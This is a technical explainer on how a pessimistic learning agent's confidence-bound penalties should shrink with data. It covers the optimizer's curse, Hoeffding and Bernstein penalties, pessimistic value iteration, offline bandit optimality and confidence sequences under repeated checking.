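# How a learning agent's pessimism should shrink as it gains experience

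## Why caution should shrink as evidence grows

A pessimistic learning agent chooses between options using deliberately low estimates of their value. It takes its best estimate of each option's value and subtracts a penalty, which is larger the less it knows about that option. This protects it from options that look good only because it has seen so little of them. As the agent gathers observations, its estimates improve, and the penalty it started with becomes too large. The rule for how the penalty changes with the data is called its schedule.

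Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Steier (2025) describes the basic loop in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. An agent observes a state, such as a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs, then chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

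The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each possible next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. The value of a policy is the total reward an agent can expect from following it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) weights later rewards less, using a discount factor γ below 1, so the value is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … from the starting state.

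A bandit is an MDP with only one state. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces a row of them, each with its own unknown average payout, and sees only the payout of the machine whose arm he pulls. Nothing he does changes the machines, so the only difficulty is estimating the averages.

In online learning, an agent acts and learns from the results, so it has to divide its trials between exploration (trying unfamiliar actions) and exploitation (repeating what has worked). In offline learning, it receives a fixed dataset that it can't add to, such as hospital records or logs of human driving. The policy that produced the data is called the logging policy. An offline agent is limited by coverage, meaning how well the data include the states and actions that a policy would visit. Exploration, as Steier points out, is no longer the bottleneck.

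### What more data can and cannot remove

After ten tosses of a coin that may be biased, an observer has only a rough idea of how often it lands heads. After ten thousand, the observer knows the frequency closely, but the next toss is still random. Researchers call the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data epistemic, and the randomness of the toss itself aleatoric.

In Chen and colleagues' bandit model, each reward equals the arm's true mean plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The average of N rewards therefore differs from the true mean by an error with variance 1/N. The standard deviation of that error is 0.1 after 100 pulls and 0.001 after a million, while the noise in the next single reward still has a standard deviation of 1.

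Pessimism here is caution about error in the agent's estimate of the average reward. An agent may also dislike variable outcomes for their own sake, as a cautious investor does, but that is a preference about risk, and it need not fade with experience. A penalty based on the spread of individual rewards, rather than on the error in their average, would stay large however much experience the agent gained.

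### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will usually get less than it expected, even if each estimate is right on average, because an option is more likely to be picked when its estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their simplest case, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, compared with 0.56 for two options and 1.54 for ten.

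Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that covers any unbiased estimates. The option that the agent picks has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The overestimate on the pick is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best option. That error averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and which option is truly best does not depend on them. So the overestimate on the pick averages zero or more.

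Arbuzov (2026) writes in *Decision System Engineering* that when options are equally good, "winning and having the largest error are the same event." Arbuzov applies the same reasoning to best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

The effect weakens as the true values move apart, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The original paper gave 0.22 because of an error in the simulation. At three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate drops to 0.07.

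More data shrink it too. If the agent averages n observations of each option, the errors shrink by a factor of √n, so the 0.85 in the first example falls to 0.085 after 100 observations of each. Real datasets rarely cover all options equally. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, show that an agent may pick an action only because the data contain few trials of it, so its average can be far too high.

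Chen and colleagues give a case in which an agent that trusts averages can keep choosing badly as its dataset grows. One arm has a true mean of 1 and the other a true mean of 0. The dataset holds one pull of the bad arm, and the rest are of the good arm. The bad arm's single reward is at least 1 with probability at least 0.15, and the good arm's average falls below 1 half the time. The agent therefore picks the bad arm at least 7.5% of the time, even with millions of pulls of the good arm.

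In an MDP, such an error can also spread to earlier decisions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, an agent can go left or right. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a second state with many actions, each worth −0.1 on average. The agent's estimate for at least one of these actions is likely to be positive by chance, so the second state looks worth visiting and the agent goes left.

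*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how much this matters in applied work. It simulates the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy can raise employment above what random assignment achieves. Evaluation with a fitted predictive model nevertheless reported gains of around 60%. All but two of the 55 published papers in its survey relied on that type of evaluation. The paper also shows that a model of the wrong form stays biased even with unlimited data, so a penalty that shrinks based only on the number of observations will not cover that error.

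### A worked example

The standard repair is to rank options by a lower confidence bound (LCB), a value that the true mean exceeds with a stated probability. For n independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality provides one. The average exceeds the true mean by t or more with a probability of at most exp(−2nt²). Setting that probability to 5% and solving for t gives

LCB = average − √(ln(20) / (2n)).

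This is the one-sided form, which guards only against overestimates. The two-sided form that Chen and colleagues use would have ln(40) in place of ln(20).

Suppose option A has averaged 0.9 over 10 trials and option B has averaged 0.7 over 1,000. The penalty is 0.387 for A and 0.039 for B, so their lower bounds are about 0.51 and 0.66. An agent that goes by averages would pick A, but a pessimistic agent picks B because its lower bound is higher.

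Now let someone else supply more trials of A, and suppose that its average holds at 0.9.

| Trials of A | Penalty on A | Bound for A | Bound for B | Pessimist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.513 | 0.661 | B |
| 20 | 0.274 | 0.626 | 0.661 | B |
| 27 | 0.236 | 0.664 | 0.661 | A |
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.778 | 0.661 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.861 | 0.661 | A |

A overtakes B at about 27 trials. Because of the square root, halving the penalty takes four times the data.

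The example leaves out two corrections. The 95% applies to each bound separately, but an agent that compares several options needs all of its bounds to hold at once. Splitting the 5% chance of error equally between A and B would move the crossing from 27 trials to 32. An agent that recomputes its bounds after every trial also needs wider bounds, because each recomputation is another chance to be wrong.

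Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how much a pessimistic agent can lose in a bandit by passing over a better option. Suppose that every average lies within its penalty of the true mean. The best option's true mean is then at most its LCB plus twice its penalty. The option that the agent picks has an LCB at least as high, and a true mean no lower than that LCB. So the agent loses at most twice the penalty on the best option. This bound doesn't depend on the penalties on the other options, so a badly covered bad option can no longer do harm, and only the number of trials of the best option matters.

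The pessimist loses nothing if B is the better option, but if A is better, the guarantee permits a loss of up to 0.77, which is too large for the guarantee to be of much use. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves that no algorithm for offline bandits can be the best possible on every individual problem. Pessimism protects against bad cases, but a less pessimistic agent will do better whenever the little-tried option is the good one.

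### What permanent pessimism costs

Suppose first that the penalty on A never shrank. After a million trials averaging 0.9, A's bound would still be 0.513, and the agent would choose B forever despite overwhelming evidence that A is better.

A shrinking penalty avoids this only if the agent gets the evidence. In the table, someone else supplied the trials of A. A pessimistic agent acting alone keeps choosing B, so B's bound rises towards 0.7 while A's stays the same, and the agent never runs the 17 further trials of A that would have made it switch. Once B's bound is close to 0.7, A would need 38 trials in all to overtake it. If A's true mean is 0.9, the agent loses 0.2 units of reward per round, or 200 over a thousand rounds.

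Groups of agents can get stuck in the same way. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies agents who each choose what looks best at the time and never explore. It proves that, with some probability, all but a few of them choose the bad arm. This can happen if the first few samples of the good arm are all 0, because no one then tries it again.

The optimistic rule adds the uncertainty term to each average instead of subtracting it. An agent that ranks options by their upper confidence bound (UCB) would add 0.387 to A's average and 0.039 to B's, and would try A at once. If A then did poorly, its upper bound would fall and the agent would stop choosing it. Chen and colleagues show that such an agent tries an option that falls short of the best by Δ only about 1/Δ² times, up to a logarithmic factor, and that its average loss per round tends to zero. However, the agent makes mistakes while it learns.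 Steier gives the example of a clinical trial, where it would be unacceptable to assign a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges.

### What can shrink, and how to judge it

An agent's caution can take three forms, and each can follow a schedule. The most direct form is the penalty, as in the worked example.

Alternatively, the agent can keep a set of plausible hypotheses and judge each option by the worst of them. After 10 trials, the set might include every mean for A from 0.51 to 1. Judging A by the lowest mean gives the same answer as the LCB, and the agent discards the low values as trials accumulate. In an MDP, the set may contain whole models of how the world responds to actions, and using the worst model may not be equivalent to subtracting a simple penalty from an estimate.

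The agent can also ask a person for help when it is unsure. In the example, it might ask whenever its bounds don't show which option is better, and so ask less often as the bounds tighten.

The test for all of them is whether the caution still covers the real error where the agent acts. Caution is calibrated if it is just large enough to exceed the real error at the stated rate.

Caution can shrink as evidence grows and still be greater than the evidence warrants. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any rewards between 0 and 1, so the margin it gives is often wider than necessary. If A's rewards can only be 0 or 1, then 9 successes in 10 trials give an exact 95% lower bound of about 0.61, compared with 0.51 from Hoeffding's inequality. A pessimist using the exact bound would still prefer B, but A would need fewer further trials to overtake it.

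Lower bounds protect the agent less when it uses them to choose between options. Suppose ten equally good options have been tried equally often, and each has a lower bound that is too high exactly 5% of the time. The agent picks the option with the highest bound, so it is overconfident about its pick whenever any of the ten bounds is too high. If the errors are independent, that happens 40% of the time. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the penalty to cover the error for all states and actions at once, with a stated probability. For ten options, a simple correction of this kind widens the Hoeffding penalty by only about a third.

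Jin and colleagues also distinguish where each kind of error matters. Overestimates hurt the agent on the actions it picks, so the penalty there must be large enough to prevent them. An oversized penalty hurts the agent on the actions the best policy would pick, because the agent may then never choose them. In the worked example, a low bound on A reduces the pessimist's reward only if A is the better option, and a bound that is too high does no harm until the agent switches to A.

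## Penalties set by the number of observations

The penalty in the worked example, √(ln(20)/(2n)), came from Hoeffding's inequality. The derivation shows why the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, and which properties of the rewards do not affect it.

### From Hoeffding's inequality to Bernstein's

Take n independent rewards between 0 and 1 with true mean μ, and let D be the sum of their deviations from μ. The average exceeds μ by at least t when D ≥ nt, which is the same as exp(λD) ≥ exp(λnt) for any positive number λ. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with a probability of at most its mean divided by that level. So the chance of such an overestimate is at most the mean of exp(λD) divided by exp(λnt). Because the rewards are independent, the mean of exp(λD) is a product of n factors, one for each reward,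 and Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). This gives

P(average − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(nλ²/8 − λnt).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²), the bound used in the worked example. For any error probability δ, the penalty is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

If the rewards span a range of B instead of 1, the penalty is B times as large. The agent can replace δ with δ/k to make its bounds on k options all hold simultaneously. With δ at 5%, going from 10 options to 1,000 raises the penalty by only 37%.

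The range is all that this penalty uses. An option whose rewards scatter widely between 0 and 1 gets the same penalty as one whose rewards barely vary, although the second average is far more accurate. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. The agent doesn't know the true variance, so Chen and colleagues quote a version by Maurer and Pontil that works with the observed variance v. For rewards between 0 and 1, its one-sided form gives

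penalty = √(2v ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The 1/n term guards against outcomes the agent has not yet seen. Suppose a reward is 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Ten trials will all give a reward of 1 about 35% of the time. The observed variance is then zero, so without the 1/n term the agent would treat the average of 1 as exact.

The following table compares the two penalties for δ = 5% and an observed standard deviation of 0.1.

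| Observations | Hoeffding penalty | Bernstein: variance term | Bernstein: 1/n term | Bernstein: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.091 | 0.956 | 1.047 |
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.027 | 0.087 | 0.114 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

With ten observations, the Bernstein penalty is larger than the whole range of the rewards, so it is useless. It falls below the Hoeffding penalty at about 85 observations, and in the long run the Hoeffding penalty is 4.5 times as large. The Bernstein penalty's advantage depends on the rewards having low variance. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for this range, the Hoeffding penalty is smaller at every n. An agent can compute both, splitting δ between them, and use whichever is smaller.

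### How fast the penalty should fall

The average of n independent rewards has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reward. A penalty proportional to 1/√n therefore always equals the same number of standard errors. A penalty of c/n shrinks faster and drops below one standard error once n exceeds (c/σ)².

The next table compares three penalties for σ = 0.5, all equal to two standard errors at n = 100. The last column gives the probability that a lower bound based on the 10/n penalty exceeds the true mean, assuming normally distributed errors.

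| Observations | Standard error | Penalty 1/√n | Penalty 10/n | Penalty 0.316/n^(1/4) | 10/n bound too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.071 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 49% |

By 10,000 observations, the 10/n bound is hardly a lower bound, and an agent that uses it chooses almost entirely by sample averages. The errors in those averages are small by then, so the agent loses little in a bandit with even coverage. The small penalty matters more when the agent compares many options or when errors add up over many steps.

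A penalty of 1/n^(1/4) is safe but shrinks more slowly than it needs to. It takes 100 million observations to fall to 0.01, while a 1/√n penalty takes 10,000. The bound on a pessimistic agent's loss in a bandit problem is proportional to the penalty, so it falls just as slowly.

The Bernstein penalty has a 1/n term but still falls as 1/√n when n is large, unless the observed variance is zero. These comparisons apply to independent observations. Correlated observations hold less information than the same number of independent ones.

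### Pessimistic value iteration

In an MDP, an action also affects which state comes next, so the agent has to estimate the value of the states each action leads to. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and let V(s) be the highest Q(s,a) in state s. Value iteration, the classical way to solve a known MDP, repeatedly replaces each Q(s,a) with the immediate reward r(s,a) plus γ times the average of V over the possible next states. Each replacement is called a backup.

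An offline agent doesn't know the probabilities of the next states, so it averages over the next states in its data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value V of a state can range from 0 to 1/(1−γ), a number called the effective horizon, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. The Hoeffding penalty on a backup scales with this range and is proportional to 1/((1−γ)√n(s,a)), where n(s,a) is the number of times the data include action a in state s.

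Jin and colleagues explain why the agent should subtract a penalty in every backup. They consider episodes with a fixed number of steps. Let ι(s,a) be the true backup, computed from the agent's own estimates for the next step, minus the agent's Q(s,a). A positive ι means that the agent has underestimated. If the agent picks the action with the highest Q in each state, its loss relative to the best policy is at most

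(expected sum of ι along the best policy's path) − (expected sum of ι along the agent's path).

Without a penalty, an agent tends to choose actions that it has overestimated. When it does, ι is negative along its own path, which adds to the loss. Jin and colleagues call this part of the loss spurious correlation. If the agent subtracts a penalty b that is at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action, ι always lies between 0 and 2b. The agent's own path then can't add to the loss, which is at most twice the expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. For a bandit, which has one state and one step, this is the bound given earlier.

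In the earlier example, an agent went left because one of many bad actions in the second state looked good by chance. A penalty at least as large as the estimation errors would keep every estimate in that state at −0.1 or below. The agent would then go right, if the data included many observations of the right turn.

The argument requires no minimum coverage. It holds even if the people collecting the data change their policy as results come in, as long as the rewards and next states come from the MDP that the agent will face. Jin and colleagues also prove that the remaining loss is largely unavoidable in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. In these MDPs, their method's guarantee matches the best possible one up to factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the episode.

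Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a version for MDPs with a finite list of states and actions. It is called VI-LCB, for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. The agent knows the reward function and has N independent observations, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It then proceeds as follows:

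1. Estimate the model. For each state s and action a, set the estimated probability of each next state to its share of the n(s,a) observations. If there are none, give all S states a probability of 1/S.
2. Set every Q(s,a) to zero.
3. Back up every Q(s,a) with a penalty. The new value is r(s,a) plus γ times the estimated average of V over the next states, minus b(s,a), or zero if that is negative.
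4. Recompute V and the penalties from the new Q-values, and repeat step 3 until the values settle.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q.

The penalty b(s,a) is of the Bernstein type. Write L for ln(N/((1−γ)δ)), v for the variance of V over the estimated next states, and c for a constant. The penalty is the larger of

√(cLv/n(s,a)) and 2cL/((1−γ)n(s,a)),

with a maximum of 1/(1−γ), plus a small allowance of 5/N. An action with no data gets the maximum penalty, so its value is zero, the lowest possible.

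Li and colleagues prove that the procedure settles on a single answer even though the penalties change from round to round. Each round multiplies the largest possible remaining error by γ. With γ = 0.99 and a million observations, about 1,830 rounds bring every Q to within one millionth of its final value.

The constants in the proof are far too cautious for practical use. Li and colleagues give c = 144 as a sufficient value and call it conservative. With γ = 0.99, δ = 5% and a million observations in total, the penalty on an action stays at its maximum until the data include that action in that state about 6,200 times. Until then, the agent values the action at zero regardless of its observed results. A practical agent would need a much smaller constant, for which the proof gives no guarantee. Counts also stop being useful when states rarely recur exactly, as with camera images, so methods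 for such problems have to replace them with an estimate such as a pseudo-count.

### What the Bernstein penalty saves

The amount of data VI-LCB needs depends on coverage. For each pair of a state s and an action a, let d*(s,a) be the share of its time that the best policy spends taking a in s, with later steps weighted less by γ. Let d_b(s,a) be that pair's share of the dataset. The coefficient C* is the largest value of d*(s,a)/d_b(s,a) over all pairs. It is 1 if the dataset has the same mix of pairs as the best policy. If it is 20, some pair is 20 times rarer in the dataset than under the best policy.

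Suppose that the agent's policy should come within ε of the best policy's value, averaged over the starting states. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analysed VI-LCB with Hoeffding penalties. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that it is enough for the number of observations N to be of order

SC*/((1−γ)⁵ε²).

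For the Bernstein version, Li and colleagues reduced this to

SC*/((1−γ)³ε²).

The first expression is larger than the second by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at an effective horizon of 100. With 10 states, C* = 2 and ε = 1 (1% of the highest possible value), the first gives 2 × 10¹¹ and the second gives 2 × 10⁷. These figures only show how the requirement scales and don't estimate how many records a real problem needs. The constant that Li and colleagues give as sufficient would multiply the second figure by about 3 million, before including logarithmic factors.

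The penalty accounts for only one factor of 100, and reusing data accounts for the other. Rashidinejad and colleagues use fresh observations in each round of backups, which simplifies the proof but divides the dataset into roughly 1/(1−γ) parts. Li and colleagues use all the data in every round, so they have to handle the estimated model and the estimated values depending on the same observations.

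The reduction in data from the penalty itself comes from how uncertainty builds up over many steps. At a horizon of 100, the Hoeffding penalty allows for next-state values anywhere between 0 and 100 at every step, a range whose square is 10,000. But the total discounted reward also lies between 0 and 100, so its variance is limited, and that variance is spread across the individual steps. Chen and colleagues show that the variance of the next state's value, averaged over the states that the best policy visits, is at most about 200 at this horizon, plus a term that shrinks along with the penalties. The data needed grows with the square of the penalty, so replacing the squared range with the variance reduces it by a factor of order 1/(1−γ).

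No method can do substantially better. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order as their requirement, apart from logarithms. Chen and colleagues' proof of a similar result shows where the exponent of 3 comes from. They construct MDPs in which most states pay 1 per step for as long as the agent stays there. In each of these states, one of two actions makes staying slightly more likely. The two probabilities of staying are both close to γ and differ by an amount proportional to (1−γ)²ε. Whether the agent stays is a random event with a variance of about 1−γ. Detecting a difference in probability takes a number of observations of the order of the variance divided by the squared difference, which is

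(1−γ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) = 1/((1−γ)³ε²).

An agent needs that many observations in most of the S states, and the data cover those states imperfectly, so the total required includes the factor SC*.

The Bernstein requirement can be smaller than the number of transition probabilities in the model, which is S² times the number of actions. The agent can then find a good policy with too little data to estimate the whole model accurately, because it only needs good estimates of the averages that affect its choices.

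Earlier methods had reached the same exponent, but only for large datasets. At a horizon of 100, the best of them needed on the order of 10¹⁰ × SC* observations before its guarantee became optimal, whereas the result of Li and colleagues applies at every level of accuracy. One of the earlier methods was a version of pessimistic Q-learning, which updates its Q-values one observation at a time and doesn't store a model. Plain pessimistic Q-learning, which uses Hoeffding penalties, has a guarantee with an exponent of 5.

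### When near-expert data help

In these results, the loss falls as 1/√N. Rashidinejad and colleagues found that it can fall as 1/N if the data come from an expert or a near-expert, even though the penalties still fall as 1/√n.

The clearest case is a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a state, acts once and gets a reward, but has no influence on the next state. With at least two states, the loss of an agent that follows the LCB rule is at most of order

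√(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N.

If the data come only from an expert, C* is 1 and only the S/N term remains. The expected loss in a state is the value lost by choosing wrongly times the probability of choosing wrongly. An analysis that bounds only the value lost always gives 1/√N. With expert data the probability is also small, because in any state with a reasonable number of observations, all of them are of the expert's action. That action therefore has the highest lower bound, and the agent copies the expert.

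The agent can still go wrong in states that are missing from the data. A state with probability p is absent from N observations with probability (1−p)^N. The chance that this state is missing and the agent later meets it is therefore p(1−p)^N, which is at most 1/(2.7N). Summing over S states gives a loss of order S/N. For 100 states and 10,000 observations, S/N is 0.01, while the full expression for C* = 2 is 0.11.

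For any C* above 1, this advantage fades once N exceeds S/(C*−1), because the 1/√N term is then the larger one. With 100 states and C* = 1.01, where at most about 1% of the data in each state come from other actions, this happens at 10,000 observations. In MDPs, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the fast rate only when C* is below 1 + 1/N, so larger datasets have to be closer to perfect. They conjecture that VI-LCB is also optimal for data slightly further from expert quality, where their upper and lower bounds don't match.

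In a plain bandit, the guarantee for the LCB rule stays at √(C*/N) however good the data are, where C* is 1 divided by the best arm's share of the data. If the best arm has more than half of the data, an agent does much better by ignoring the rewards and choosing the arm with the most pulls. For example, if each of 100 pulls had an 80% chance of being of the best arm, the chance that another arm has as many pulls is at most about 2 in 10 billion. For the LCB rule, √(C*/N) is 0.11. But copying the most common choice is only safe if the logging policy was good, and the agent may have no way to check that. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the LCB rule can't achieve the best possible rate for every C* in a bandit unless the agent knows roughly what C* is.

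### Whether to subtract the penalty at all

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* questions whether an offline agent should be pessimistic in the first place. It studies bandits with k arms and agents that choose the arm with the highest value of

average + α/√n,

where n is the number of pulls of that arm. Let β = √(2 ln(k/δ)), the multiplier that makes all k confidence bounds hold at once with probability 1−δ. Setting α = −β gives the LCB rule, α = 0 means going by averages, and α = β gives the optimistic UCB rule.

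In the paper, regret is the best arm's mean minus the expected mean of the arm that the agent picks. The worst case is the set of true means that maximizes regret for a fixed number of pulls of each arm. For any α between −β and β, the regret is at most 12√(ln(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the number of pulls of the least-tried arm and δ is suitably small. No algorithm can achieve worst-case regret of smaller order than 1/√n_min, so every rule in this range is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that its worst case is about as good as any algorithm's.

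This is because the least-tried arm may be the best, in which case a pessimist tends to pass it over, or the worst, in which case an optimist tends to pick it. The guarantee of losing at most twice the best arm's penalty doesn't help in the worst case, because the best arm may have the fewest pulls. All of these rules use the same 1/√n and find the best arm once every arm has enough data, so they differ only while some arms have few observations.

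The worst case therefore gives no reason to prefer pessimism. The paper's proof that no algorithm is best on every problem compares each algorithm with the best minimax-optimal one for the problem at hand. It uses two problems with two arms each, where arm 1 is better in the first and arm 2 is better by the same amount in the second. A rule that leans towards arm 1 does very well on the first problem and worse on the second. No single rule can match both this rule and the one that leans towards arm 2.

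The gap is large as a ratio. On at least one problem, any algorithm's regret is more than

n_min/(n_min + 4) × exp(β₀²/4 + β₀√n_min/4)

times the best achievable, where β₀ is a positive constant that depends on how much worst-case performance one is willing to give up. If β₀ = 1, this is about 15 for 100 pulls of the less-tried arm and about 90 billion for 10,000. But these are ratios between very small numbers. In the pair of problems that the proof uses, an agent that simply goes by averages picks the wrong arm less than 3 times in 10 million when the less-tried arm has 100 pulls. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the choice of algorithm costs much in those problems.

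The paper's simulations show that the choice of rule can matter when the data is less even. They use 100 arms with means spaced about 0.01 apart, from 1 down to nearly 0, and normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1. Each comparison averages 500 runs. In two of the datasets, one arm has 30% of the pulls and the other 99 share the rest equally. That arm is the best in one dataset and the tenth best in the other, and the LCB rule did best in both. The UCB rule did best in the other two datasets. In one of these, the best arm has only 1 in 10,000 of the pulls, and in the other, the ten best arms have very few.

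The LCB rule has an advantage when there are many arms, because it needs only one good arm to be well sampled, while the UCB rule needs all of the bad arms to be. Suppose that m of the k arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one pull each. The LCB rule then has a better regret bound than the UCB rule with a probability of at least 1 − m!(k−m)!/k!. This lower bound is 50% for one well-sampled arm out of two and 99.6% for five out of ten. In simulations of up to 10,000 problems for each number of arms, each rule was best on half of the problems with two arms, but the share on which the LCB rule was best quickly approached 100% as the number of arms grew.

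Random coverage is an assumption. Doctors and drivers usually choose reasonable actions, so the LCB rule should have an even larger advantage on their records. The rule would do badly on records of a policy that systematically avoided the best actions.

The paper also offers a criterion under which pessimism does better. It divides the regret on each problem by the error a good estimator would make in estimating the best arm's mean if it knew which arm was best. For the LCB rule, this ratio is never more than a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of observations. For the UCB rule and for choosing the arm with the highest average, the ratio can exceed that bound by any factor. The LCB rule therefore has large regret only when the best arm's mean is hard to estimate. Anyone who uses this criterion accepts large regret in those cases, including the ones in which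 the UCB rule would have found the best arm.

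## Confidence bounds that stay valid as data keep arriving

The guarantees for the Hoeffding and Bernstein penalties hold only for a sample size the agent fixes in advance. An agent that learns as it acts recomputes its bounds after every observation and switches to a new option the first time that option looks better. A 95% bound is wrong at most 5% of the time at any given sample size, but the chance that it is wrong at least once across all the sample sizes the agent checks is higher.

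### What repeated checking does to a 95% interval

Clinical trials face the same problem when researchers look at interim results. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, considers a trial that compares two equally effective treatments, with a test at the 5% level after each equal-sized group of patients. The chance that at least one test shows a significant difference rises with the number of tests as follows:

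| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Ten independent checks would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Here the rate is only 19% because each check reuses all the earlier data, so the checks tend to be right or wrong together.

Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that organizers had analysed the results of 33 while the trials were under way. Organizers of 38 trials answered a question about stopping rules, and 22 of those trials had no such rule.

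The last row of the table follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which dates from the 1920s. Under this law, the error in an average of n independent rewards, measured in standard errors, keeps returning to nearly √(2 ln ln n) however many observations arrive. That quantity grows without limit, so an interval with a constant multiplier is certain to miss the true mean eventually. Balsubramani (2020), in *p-value peeking and estimating extrema*, gives an old name for exploiting this, "sampling to reach a foregone conclusion".

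The quantity grows extremely slowly. It is 1.7 at 100 observations, 2.1 at 10,000 and 2.3 at a million, and it reaches 3 only at about 10³⁹. A bound with a multiplier of 3 can fail at any time, but the law guarantees failure only over runs far longer than any agent will have.

Simulations can't show that a boundary is safe forever, because the error rate could still rise after any finite number of samples. For example, *Sequential Nonparametric Testing with the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (2015) recommends a constant for its test on the basis of experiments, then proves that the constant is unsound in the limit of infinitely many samples.

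### Splitting the error allowance

Researchers who know how many checks they will make can use a stricter significance level for each one. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, Pocock set the level at 1.58% per check for five checks and 1.06% for ten. McPherson had reached almost the same figure for ten checks four years earlier, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

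An agent with no planned end can divide its allowance over an endless series of checks, as long as the shares add up to δ. The usual choice gives the check at n observations a share of

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

These shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, so all of them hold at once with probability at least 1−δ. With δ at 5%, the first check gets about 3% and the hundredth gets 0.0003%.

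For rewards between 0 and 1, the two-sided Hoeffding penalty becomes

√(ln(π²n²/(3δ))/(2n)),

which falls as √(ln n/n). The method is simple and still in use: *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) relies on the same split. It is wasteful, though, because it pays for every check as if it were a new chance of error. The average after 10,001 observations is almost the same as the average after 10,000.

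### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) construct sequences that use the overlap in data between successive checks.

The construction starts from the same quantity as Hoeffding's inequality. With D again the sum of the rewards' deviations from their mean, let

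M = exp(λD − nλ²/8).

M starts at 1, and each new reward multiplies it by a factor whose mean is at most 1. It therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a game that is fair or worse. Balsubramani sets out the key step: no rule for when to stop can raise the gambler's expected wealth above 1. Suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 1/δ. By Markov's inequality, the chance of ever getting there is at most δ. Rearranging M < 1/δ gives a bound that holds at every n:

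average − μ < ln(1/δ)/(λn) + λ/8.

This bound holds no matter how many times the agent checks it, without splitting δ across the checks. But the λ/8 term never shrinks, so an agent using this bound would always be pessimistic by at least that amount.

Howard and colleagues remove the floor on the width by dividing time into epochs that grow geometrically and using a smaller λ in each. If each epoch is twice as long as the last, a million observations take only about 20 epochs, so the agent splits δ among epochs instead of observations. Giving epoch k a share of δ proportional to 1/k² adds a term proportional to ln k. Observation n falls in epoch k ≈ log₂ n, so ln k is roughly ln ln n, and the width falls as √(ln ln n/n). The law of the iterated logarithm rules out any faster rate.

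For rewards between 0 and 1, their formula gives a two-sided half-width of

0.85 √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ))/n).

The next table compares the half-widths of 95% intervals.

| Observations | Fixed sample size (Hoeffding) | Allowance split as 1/n² | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.259 | 0.200 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0336 | 0.0211 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00136 | 0.00399 | 0.00217 |

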